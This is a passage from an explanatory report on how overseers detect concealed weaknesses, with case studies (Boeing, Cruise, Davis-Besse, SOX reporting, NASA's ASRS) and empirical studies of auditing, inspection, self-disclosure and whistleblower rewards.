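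Congress addressed the nondisclosure separately, in a law passed in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about any system that can act without a command from the pilots, including the ways it can fail. Under that rule, it would be hard to argue that the MCAS documents were purely internal.

Earlier disclosure might not have prevented the crashes. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew what MCAS could do and estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Disclosure in 2016 might have had more effect, because the FAA had not yet certified the aircraft and could have demanded changes without grounding a fleet.

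### Cruise's incomplete crash report

Boeing could say that nobody had asked for its simulator results, but Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, left out something the overseer had specifically requested.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car did not detect that she was underneath it. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

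Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to NHTSA. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), Cruise employees described the accident in a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the form required details of what happened after the crash. Cruise did not correct the omission in another report ten days after the accident.

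NHTSA nevertheless had the evidence almost from the start, because Cruise gave it the full video on the day of the written report. A company that hands over the video has hardly hidden the event, and some employees may have thought the video would be enough to show what had happened. But an overseer with too many reports to read may never open a video attached to a misleading summary.

Claims Journal (2024) reported that in November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years while Cruise ran a safety compliance programme and sent them annual reports. They gave the company credit for publishing its internal investigation, removing the employees responsible, and sharing some privileged documents under a limited waiver. A company can therefore use privilege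 to keep its lawyers' findings private while it has a chance of avoiding an investigation, then offer them in return for leniency if one begins.

The fine was trivial for a company of Cruise's size, and losing its permits mattered far more. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because regulators concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

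The form's wording also made the case easier to prove. Because it asked for a description of events after the crash, a report that omitted the dragging was false. If it had asked only for "a description of the incident", Cruise could have argued that its account was brief but true.

### The graded rule in financial reporting

Safety regulators often let companies decide which internal findings are serious enough to report. US financial law is more precise. Listed companies must assess their *internal controls*, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of their accounts, such as requiring a second person to approve a payment. They must disclose more serious weaknesses to a wider audience.

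| Grade | Meaning | Who must learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control does not reliably prevent or catch errors | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee the accounts to know | The audit committee (directors who oversee the accounts) and the outside auditor |
| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will go unnoticed | The public, through the company's published reports |

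Suppose one clerk can both approve invoices and pay them. This may be a simple deficiency if she handles only office supplies, but it could be a material weakness if she handles most of the company's spending and nobody reviews the totals, even if she has never stolen anything. Unlike most safety reporting triggers, the definition of a material weakness depends on what could go wrong, so a company cannot wait for an actual error before it reports.

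The grades keep trivial faults from being made public, and the audit committee hears about problems that management might prefer to keep to itself. But the grades also give managers a strong reason to choose the middle one, because it keeps the weakness private. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 therefore requires the auditors of larger companies to give their own opinion on the controls.

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, tested whether companies obey the rule. It is normally hard to tell a company with an unreported weakness from a healthy one, so they chose companies that had later restated their accounts to correct errors they could trace to weak controls. Every company in the sample therefore had a weakness when it published the original figures. They then checked what each company had said about its controls at the time.

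Only 32.4% of the companies had reported a material weakness. The others and their auditors had called the controls effective. The share that reported also fell over time, which suggests that inexperience with a new rule does not fully explain the low rate.

Some companies probably did not know about their weaknesses, so the other 67.6% is not a measure of dishonesty. But incentives seem to have mattered. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report if they were large, needed to raise money, or paid their auditors more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report if their auditors had put in more effort, if they had recently changed auditors, or if they had new managers, who can blame a weakness on their predecessors.

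The sample leaves out companies that found a weakness and fixed it before it caused an error. Such companies may report more often, so 32.4% could be too low for weaknesses in general. Even so, the figure suggests that a clean report is weak evidence that a company has no weakness. Suppose 100 companies in every 1,000 have a material weakness, 32 of them report it, and no healthy company reports one by mistake. That leaves 968 clean reports, 68 of them wrong. An investor who reads a clean report should therefore lower her estimate of the chance of a weakness only from 10% to about 7%, a small change given how expensive the assessment is.

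A later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134 of them, about 20%, had reported material weaknesses before announcing the restatement, according to Global Compliance News (2015). The American Accounting Association noted that these companies were more likely to face penalties afterwards than those that had not reported weaknesses. The researchers suggested that managers who have disclosed a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it.

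The companies that reported may also have had worse problems, which would attract penalties anyway. But if the researchers are right, companies were penalised for obeying the law, and others learned not to report. Rice and her colleagues recommended stricter enforcement against companies that fail to report, but conceded that this would be difficult because the grading depends so much on judgement.

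### The internal record as a substitute and as evidence

Writing a weakness down can make people feel that they have dealt with it. Boeing carried its ten-second finding from one version of a document to the next for three years, and each version looked like careful engineering. United's notice to its crews was a real safety measure, but it also let the airline close the matter. In both cases, the company recorded the weakness internally instead of reporting it to someone who could have done more.

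The same record can later show that a report left something out. Congressional investigators could reconstruct what Boeing's staff knew because engineers had put their doubts in emails. Cruise's own video contradicted its written account. European data protection law requires organisations to log breaches so that omissions from their reports can be found.

Internal disclosures can help an overseer prevent harm only if the overseer sees them before an accident. Investigators read Boeing's emails after 346 people had died, whereas inspectors at American nuclear plants can read the plants' internal problem records while the reactors are running. Access to official files may not be enough. Boeing's December 2018 presentation to the FAA about MCAS acknowledged that engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one. That reasoning was in a June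 2016 email but not in the formal certification records.

Giving an overseer access to internal records can also discourage people from writing things down. If a record can prove that the company knew about a hazard, managers may ask staff to discuss hazards by telephone. A law can counter this by specifying which records a company must keep and penalising it when they are missing, but it is much easier to require staff to log data breaches than to log their doubts. Employees do have their own reason to put warnings in writing, because an engineer who emails her manager about a hazard can prove after an accident that she spoke up. The same email may be the best evidence against a manager who ignored it.

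## How do aviation and nuclear regulators learn of companies' mistakes?

American aviation and nuclear regulators get candid reports in opposite ways. A pilot can report her own mistake to NASA, which removes the names before the FAA reads the report. A nuclear plant must keep an internal register of its problems, which government inspectors who work at the plant can read.

### Aviation reports without names

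According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that pilots would not trust a reporting programme run by a body that could also punish them, so it asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976, about 16 months after the crash of TWA Flight 514.

Anyone, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants, can send NASA a safety report under the procedure described in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts can use to ask questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. If the hazard is urgent, NASA promptly alerts the FAA after removing the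 names.

The returned strip is the reporter's proof that she filed. Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above her assigned altitude and reports it to NASA. If radar data lead the FAA to the same event, it can still investigate and make a finding against her. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified.
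- The FAA has not found her in violation in an enforcement case in the previous five years.
- She sent NASA the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

This is a better deal than the reporting credit a polluter gets. A polluter that discloses a violation tells the regulator about something it might never have found, whereas the pilot's report doesn't make the FAA any more likely to catch her, and it protects her if she is caught.

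The promise does not cover reports of crimes or accidents. NASA forwards these with the names still on them, sending crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA. It tells people not to send it either kind, and gives hijacking and drug running as examples of crimes.

NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 safety reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, a slower month, it received 8,846. More than half came from airline and air-taxi pilots, and only 266 came from controllers. That month NASA sent 36 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard. Since the system began, it has issued about one alert for every 280 reports. But NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. Voluntary reports had described the dangers around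 Reagan airport for years before the 2025 collision.

### What airlines and manufacturers must report

NASA's *Supporting Statement* describes ASRS as a system for individuals, and the FAA learns little from ASRS about which company has a problem. It learns this from mandatory reports instead. An airline must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. It must also report listed defects to the FAA within 96 hours, and a manufacturer must report a listed failure in one of its products within 24 hours of determining that it occurred. Reporting an event to NASA does not remove any of these duties.

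Airlines can also disclose their own violations voluntarily. The FAA normally closes the case without a fine if the airline came forward before the FAA found out, the violation was inadvertent, and the airline stopped it at once and agreed on a permanent fix. FAA inspectors are supposed to check that the fix works.

In March 2007, Southwest Airlines used this programme to disclose that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft. It should have grounded them until it had inspected them, but an FAA supervisor, whom auditors later described as too close to the airline, accepted the disclosure while Southwest kept flying them for about another week. Some of the aircraft had cracks. Two FAA inspectors eventually took the matter to Congress. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million and settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

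The programme succeeded in getting Southwest to report the weakness to the regulator. It failed because the official who granted credit for reporting did not insist on the repair. A fine came years later, too late to protect the passengers who flew in the meantime.

### Two criticisms of voluntary reports

One criticism of voluntary reports is that they can't be used to measure how often something happens. The FAA agrees, and warns against using ASRS data to identify trends, because people report only some events and NASA does not investigate most reports. Suppose pilots report 10% of 1,000 near misses one year and 15% of 800 the next. The number of reports would rise from 100 to 120 even though there were fewer near misses.

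People in the industry tend to interpret both rises and falls in the number of reports as good news. When ASRS reports rose sharply in 2023, NASA called it a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. In 2025, monthly reports to a programme for charter operators fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) listed better safety performance as one possible explanation, along with the season and fewer people reporting. Both interpretations could be right, but the counts can't show whether they are.

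The usual reply is that the reports serve a different purpose. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* argues that they complement mandatory reports and statistical monitoring by explaining why a person or a system failed. That seems right, if incomplete. Radar can show that two aircraft passed too close, but not that both crews misread the same line on a chart.

An overseer needs to choose its own sample to estimate how often mistakes happen. NASA tried this from 2001 to 2004 by telephoning thousands of airline pilots and asking what they had recently experienced. GAO later judged the survey a successful proof of concept, but found flaws that would need fixing before anyone repeated it. NASA at first refused to release the results, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines.

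The other criticism is that the promise shields repeat offenders. The five-year condition is meant to prevent this. The FAA can still record a violation when it waives the penalty, so a pilot it catches twice in five years will not get a second waiver. But the condition applies only to violations the FAA has discovered. A careless pilot could report ten mistakes to NASA in a year, and once NASA had removed the names, nobody could tell that the same person had made them all.

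Without the promise, though, she would probably have reported none of them, and the FAA can still act on anything it learns from another source. The loss is therefore small in practice where most pilots make a few mistakes, but it would be more serious if a handful of people caused most of the danger.

### What nuclear plants must report

Reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) identify the company that made them. The NRC says it needs the reports mainly so that it can act at once if the public is in danger and have accurate information when the public is worried. Plant staff telephone a duty officer at NRC headquarters, who is available around the clock.

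| Deadline | Examples of what a plant must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | An emergency that the plant has declared; a decision to depart from the licence's operating limits in order to protect the public |
| 4 hours | A shutdown that those limits require; an unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor; a safety event about which the plant plans a press release |
| 8 hours | Serious degradation of the plant or its main safety barriers; a condition that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job |
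| 60 days | A written account of most such events, with their causes and the corrective action |

The telephone deadlines come from eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, as in force in July 2026. A 2000 rule introduced the 60-day limit and dropped some reports on events of little safety significance (NRC, *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations*, 2000).

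Several of these triggers do not require any harm. If a plant discovers that a design error could have prevented it from cooling the reactor, it has eight hours to notify the NRC by telephone, even if the cooling system has never failed. But a plant need not make an eight-hour report about one failed component, such as a pump, if a duplicate in the same system was available to do its work.

Companies must also report defects. If a plant or one of its suppliers suspects that a part has a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, it has 60 days to evaluate the problem. Once a director or responsible officer learns that the defect is real, the company must notify the NRC within two days and send a written report within 30 days. A director who knowingly fails to report can be fined personally, so individuals as well as companies have a reason to report.

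In September 2026 the NRC proposed to revise its requirements for reporting defects and non-emergency events and to reduce routine reporting, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had asked the NRC to eliminate reporting requirements that the institute considered administrative. The NRC plans to publish the final rule on March 31, 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

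### The register of known problems

The plant must still record the broken pump in its *corrective action programme*, an internal register of known problems and what the plant is doing about them. Federal rules require plants to identify and correct conditions that affect the quality of safety equipment. Workers record much more than that, including leaking valves and missing signatures, and a plant can add thousands of entries a year.

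A worker who notices a problem writes a condition report, which goes into the plant's internal register. Managers grade each report by seriousness and assign someone to deal with it. If the problem is serious, the plant must also find the cause and prevent a recurrence. Inside Government Contracts' *NRC Draft Cybersecurity Breach Rules* (2014) describes a draft rule that would set deadlines of up to eight hours for notifying the NRC of attacks and warning signs. Plants would record other failures in their security programmes in the register within 24 hours.

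The NRC stations at least two *resident inspectors* at each operating plant. They have offices there, walk around the site, and can read the register. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper by the NRC's head of operations, lists how inspectors have used the register. They reviewed entries routinely, looked for trends twice a year, and followed up a few selected problems in depth each year. Every two years, a team examined the whole programme.

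With this access, the NRC can learn about a weakness without the plant having to decide whether it is reportable. But inspectors can study only a small fraction of the entries closely, so they have to choose well. Suppose a plant adds 5,000 entries in a year, five of them pointing to a serious hazard, and inspectors investigate ten. If they picked at random, they would have about a 1% chance of including even one of the five. If they first skimmed everything and made a shortlist of 100 that contained four of the five, picking ten from the list would raise the chance to about 35%. (The figures are invented.)

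This access could discourage plants from recording problems, but the NRC's policy on fines gives them a reason to do so. When a violation is minor, not deliberate and not a repeat, the NRC normally imposes no fine if the plant records the problem in the register and fixes it. Leaving out an embarrassing problem can therefore lead to a fine that the plant would have avoided by recording it. The law also forbids companies from punishing workers for raising safety concerns, and workers can take a concern directly to the NRC.

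King reports that inspections of the register led to 972 findings in ten years, more than any other inspection procedure. All but 12 were in the lowest of four grades of seriousness. That could mean plants catch their serious problems early, or that inspectors who read the register mostly notice small ones.

### Davis-Besse

The worst known failure of this arrangement took place at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Its cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When such water leaks, it leaves white crystals, and hot, damp boric acid can corrode through ordinary steel. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel found a hole about the size of a football. The acid had corroded through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, to hold back the high-pressure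 water.

The plant had plenty of evidence of corrosion. Staff found boric acid on the lid during refuelling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000, and left some of it there each time because a structure above the lid made it hard to reach. The plant had considered cutting larger openings in that structure but kept postponing the work. In April 2000, a condition report in the register included photographs of rust-red deposits flowing from the openings around the lid. The crystals should have been white, so the colour suggested that steel was corroding. Rust particles were also clogging the filters in radiation monitors, and workers had to replace the filters far more often than usual.

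Staff blamed leaks from joints above the lid. This was plausible because those joints had leaked before, but it also meant each new sign already seemed to have an explanation. The plant recorded that it had cleaned the lid in 2000, though it had not removed all the acid.

In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks around its nozzles, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors about their nozzles. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect the nozzles by the end of the year or justify a delay. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown in the spring. It told the NRC that earlier inspections had found no sign of leaking nozzles, but did not make clear that the deposits had hidden many nozzles from view. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to persuade the NRC that the plant could safely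 keep running.

NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down by December 31, 2001, then agreed to let it run until February 16. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the decision. The NRC's chairman disputed this conclusion. Staff had judged the risk from cracked nozzles acceptable for six more weeks, but had not considered a hole in the lid because nobody had told them there might be one.

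But the NRC's inspectors could have discovered it earlier. They had access to the condition report from April 2000. The inspector general found that inspectors at the plant knew about the boric acid but did not recognise what it meant or alert their regional office. GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified the corrosion. The inspectors had not been trained to look for this kind of damage, and the NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so the regional office gave more attention to other plants.

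The red deposits were in the register, with photographs, almost two years before anyone found the hole, so an inspector who understood boric acid could have asked to see the bare metal. But the register was of little use to people at headquarters, who were relying on FirstEnergy's letters in late 2001. Nobody there compared the letters with the plant's own records until after the hole was found, when the photographs helped show that the letters were false.

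The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005, the agency's largest fine at the time. In 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted two former employees of concealing information from the NRC or misleading it, and both received probation. A contractor was acquitted. The plant remained shut for two years, which cost the company about $600 million, or roughly 18 times as much as the two payments combined.

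### Cutting inspection hours

After Davis-Besse, the NRC ordered plants to inspect their reactor lids regularly and trained its inspectors to look for boric acid corrosion. More recently, it has been cutting its inspections. In July 2025 it told inspectors to check the minimum number of samples under each procedure, instead of the average number they had normally aimed for, according to King. In March 2026 the commissioners approved King's proposals for further cuts (Herrera, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). Together, the changes reduce routine inspection of a typical site by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. King's plan ends the team inspections of the register that took place every two years, though regional offices can still send a team if they have concerns. It also reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion.

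The staff's case has some merit. None of the 12 more serious findings from the register came from the team inspections. Emergency shutdowns are about half as common as in the early 2000s, and events that could have led toward an accident have fallen by about 60%. Both declines depend little on how hard inspectors look. Many plants have also replaced their old reactor lids with ones that resist cracking better.

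The number of inspection findings is weaker evidence of safety because findings fell to a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again afterwards. King's paper gives the figure less weight for this reason. It also concedes that inspectors may miss some hidden problems without the large teams, and may be slower to notice that a plant is getting worse.

The NRC is also changing which problems inspectors write up. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that inspectors received new thresholds in June, meant to make their decisions more consistent. Under King's proposal, a problem generally appears as a finding in a public inspection report only if it has actually affected the plant. A problem that might reduce reliability in the future is classed as minor. The plant still has to correct it, but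 outsiders may never hear of it. Rusty deposits on a lid that nobody had shown to be leaking might well count as minor. The senior official for the NRC region that includes Davis-Besse did not concur with King's paper, and the NRC has kept the objection and its response private.

### Conditions the two systems depend on

ASRS depends on many similar events. American airspace has tens of thousands of flights a day, all under the same rules, so analysts may receive several reports of the same confusing instruction before it causes a fatal accident. The United States has fewer than 100 power reactors, but many share designs and materials, so cracks at one plant were a sign that Davis-Besse might have them too. An industry in which every installation is different would learn less from each report.

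The nuclear system depends more on people who can understand what they read. Inspectors need to be at the plant often enough to know what is normal there, and have the technical training to recognise anything unusual. NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.

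Both regulators can also stop someone from operating. A pilot cannot fly without a licence, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. For FirstEnergy, the fines were small compared with the cost of having a reactor shut down for two years. But a company will take this threat less seriously if it expects the regulator to negotiate, as the NRC did over the date of the Davis-Besse inspection.

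Finally, the people who report have their own reasons to prevent accidents. Pilots are on board when an aircraft crashes. Nuclear companies have a reason to worry about one another's safety, because federal law makes every reactor operator contribute if the damages from a severe accident anywhere in the country exceed the plant's own insurance. Each could owe more than $150 million per reactor. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies also set up an institute to inspect and rate one another's plants. These arrangements did not stop FirstEnergy from misleading the NRC to avoid an early shutdown, probably because its staff did not believe that the lid was in danger.

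## Which enforcement measures have been shown to make reports more truthful?

Case histories such as Davis-Besse can show how a false report came about, but not which remedy would have prevented it. Testing a remedy requires researchers to compare organisations subject to it with similar ones that were not, and to check the facts independently of the reports. This is easier for pollution than for most hazards, because there are thousands of factories to compare and an independent engineer can take a second sample from the same chimney.

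### Auditors the polluter does not choose

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends the results to the state regulator. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants paid 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them. Factory owners then asked a court to abolish the scheme, arguing that nobody followed up on the reports.

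Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
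- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They had engineers from independent colleges back-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old system and found that false reports were common. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. Under the new rules, that share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

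Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The rules therefore seem to have mattered more than the choice of firm. This comparison addresses the concern that more honest auditors might have been more likely to join the new scheme, which would make it look better than it was.

A check rate of 20% makes large-scale lying risky. If an auditor falsifies results at ten plants, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of a back-check, the chance that engineers will visit at least one of them is

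1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old system, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The size of this difference is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

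The experiment cannot show which of the four changes made reports more truthful, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Testing every combination would have taken 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few for reliable comparisons. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can take the extra money and still report falsely. An auditor hired by the plant still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks.

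There is suggestive evidence about two of the changes, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. The pollution levels that auditors reported at the reformed plants had been falling, but they jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Auditors who had recently had a back-check at a plant under the old system also became more accurate at such plants. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, and they call the back-check result tentative.

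The reform made reports more accurate but did not lead more plants to file them. About 70% of the reformed plants submitted a report each year, compared with 74% of the other plants one year and 64% the next, and both differences could be due to chance. The plants that did not report under the old system may have included some of the dirtiest. An overseer that adopted the Gujarat reforms would still need a way to deal with companies that do not report.

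The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warn that back-checkers might collude with auditors over time. Something similar seems to have happened in China, where the government assigned outside firms to run cities' air monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) finds that cities then gave contracts to their assigned firms, and that air pollution dropped around the time of signing. The Chinese reform led to more of these contracts where officials were young enough for promotion, but not where they were 58 or older. Assigning an auditor may therefore achieve little if the organisation can still offer the auditor other business.

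### More inspections

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also tested whether the Gujarat regulator could improve compliance by inspecting more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and found that compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to pollute most up to ten times a year. The extra visits, which were assigned at random, found fewer extreme violators. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

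Random checks worked well in the audit experiment, probably because they targeted auditors rather than factories. An auditor who might face a back-check at any plant has a reason to be honest at all of them. A random inspection of a factory gives the regulator information about that factory only, and most factories are not extreme violators. Random checks are therefore better for testing whether reports are true, while targeted checks are better for finding the worst offenders.

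Regulators need information to choose their targets well, and the researchers found that the Gujarat regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted. Better measurement can help. *Informed Enforcement* reports that after China introduced real-time air pollution monitors, local officials took more action against polluters and chose their targets better, and total pollution fell.

### Self-audits compared with official visits

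An experiment in Norway compared what companies reported about themselves with what officials found. From 2008 to 2010, the environment agency checked companies that imported goods from Asia, such as electronics and toys, that might contain illegal hazardous substances. It randomly chose both the companies, within groups based on type and size, and how to check them. In 420 cases the company filled in a form about its own compliance and posted it to the agency, and in 114 an official visited and filled in the same form.

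Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, found that the forms revealed a violation in 54% of the visits but only 30% of the self-audits. Because the agency had assigned the type of check at random, the true rates should have been about the same. The self-audits therefore missed around 44% of the companies with a violation that a visit would have revealed:

1 − 0.30/0.54 ≈ 0.44

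The true figure is higher if the officials missed some violations too. But not every omission was necessarily a lie, because some companies may not have understood the rules. The agency also did not record how serious each violation was, so the companies may have left out mostly minor ones.

Audits seem to have improved later compliance. The agency found violations at 26% of companies it had audited the year before and 41% of those it had not. A visit reduced the violation rate by 28 percentage points and a self-audit by 12. But most of the checks were self-audits, so part of the improvement may come from companies learning which answers cause trouble.

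The agency also sent some companies a letter announcing that audits would become much more frequent. It later found violations at 41% of the companies that got the letter and 33% of those that did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Telle suggests that companies ignored the threat because the agency usually gave them a warning for a first violation and penalised them only if they failed to respond. A company could therefore wait for an inspector and fix the problem afterwards. In the reporting inequality, raising the chance of detection, *p*, has little effect when the penalty, *F*, is close to zero.

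### Monitoring on a known schedule

Under the US Clean Air Act, some air quality monitors run on a fixed schedule of one day in six. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data, which also cover the other days, and found that air quality was significantly worse when the monitors were off. The gap came from brief cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts.

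Every reading in such a city can be accurate and the overall picture still false. Suppose the legal limit for average pollution is 12 units, and a city has 11 units on monitored days and 13 on the other five. The official average is 11, so the city complies. The true average is

(11 + 5 × 13)/6 ≈ 12.7

so it is breaking the law. Back-checks on the same days would confirm the false picture, because the readings themselves are correct. If the overseer chose the days at random and kept them secret, it could take the same number of readings without giving the city a chance to prepare.

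Even a secret schedule would not help if the organisation could switch off the monitor. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked for local governments that skipped measurements when they expected bad air, by comparing gaps in the data with the pollution alerts that local governments issue from their own forecasts. One monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer samples on alert days. Mu and colleagues picked this monitor because people already suspected it had been deliberately shut down during a traffic jam in 2013, so the figure doesn't show how common the practice is. But an overseer could use the same method on other self-reports by checking whether data go missing when the organisation expects a bad result.

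### Companies that confess

The EPA's audit policy lowers fines for companies that disclose their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these companies less, which seems justified if the improvement was real, because inspectors can safely spend their time elsewhere when companies run better internal checks.

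In a 2008 version of the research, however, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean records, not at those with worse histories, where an overseer would most want it. A regulator that reduces its scrutiny of every company that reports its own violations may therefore include some that have not changed.

The companies also chose whether to disclose, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. A company that hires a better safety manager might start disclosing violations and causing fewer accidents, even if disclosure itself had no effect.

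The kinds of violations companies disclose are another reason for caution. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that these were typically minor, and were more likely than violations found by ordinary enforcement to involve paperwork and less likely to involve actual emissions.

### Publicity and rewards for whistleblowers

In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers it had fined, generally only when the fine was above roughly $40,000. Employers fined slightly more than this are probably much like those fined slightly less, so the rule created something close to an experiment. Matthew Johnson used it in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) to examine what happened at other workplaces nearby.

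After OSHA issued a press release about a workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at others in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. But Johnson measured how well employers followed the safety rules, not whether they reported their own failures honestly.

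Publicity could make reports more truthful if a regulator publicises only the weaknesses its inspectors uncover, because companies would have more to lose by concealing them. It could have the opposite effect if weaknesses that companies report themselves get the same publicity, since honesty would then hurt them too. OSHA's press releases were about violations that inspectors had found, so Johnson's result does not support naming and shaming companies that report voluntarily.

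Rewards for whistleblowers can bring out information even when the company stays silent. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The law matters most in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as health care. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) compared these industries with others, using 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where the rewards did not apply.

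Money is a plausible explanation, because whistleblowers often suffered at work for reporting. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person was fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. But fraud may also be easier to recognize in health care than in other industries. A billing clerk who sees charges for treatment that nobody received has clear evidence, while an employee of a manufacturer may see only a small part of a complicated scheme.

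The percentages also do not show that rewards exposed more fraud overall. Suppose journalists and regulators would have uncovered 100 frauds on their own, and rewards led employees to expose 40 of these first. The employees' share would rise from zero to 40%, but the total would stay at 100. The researchers could count only frauds that had come to light, so they could not rule this out directly.

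### Ranking the measures

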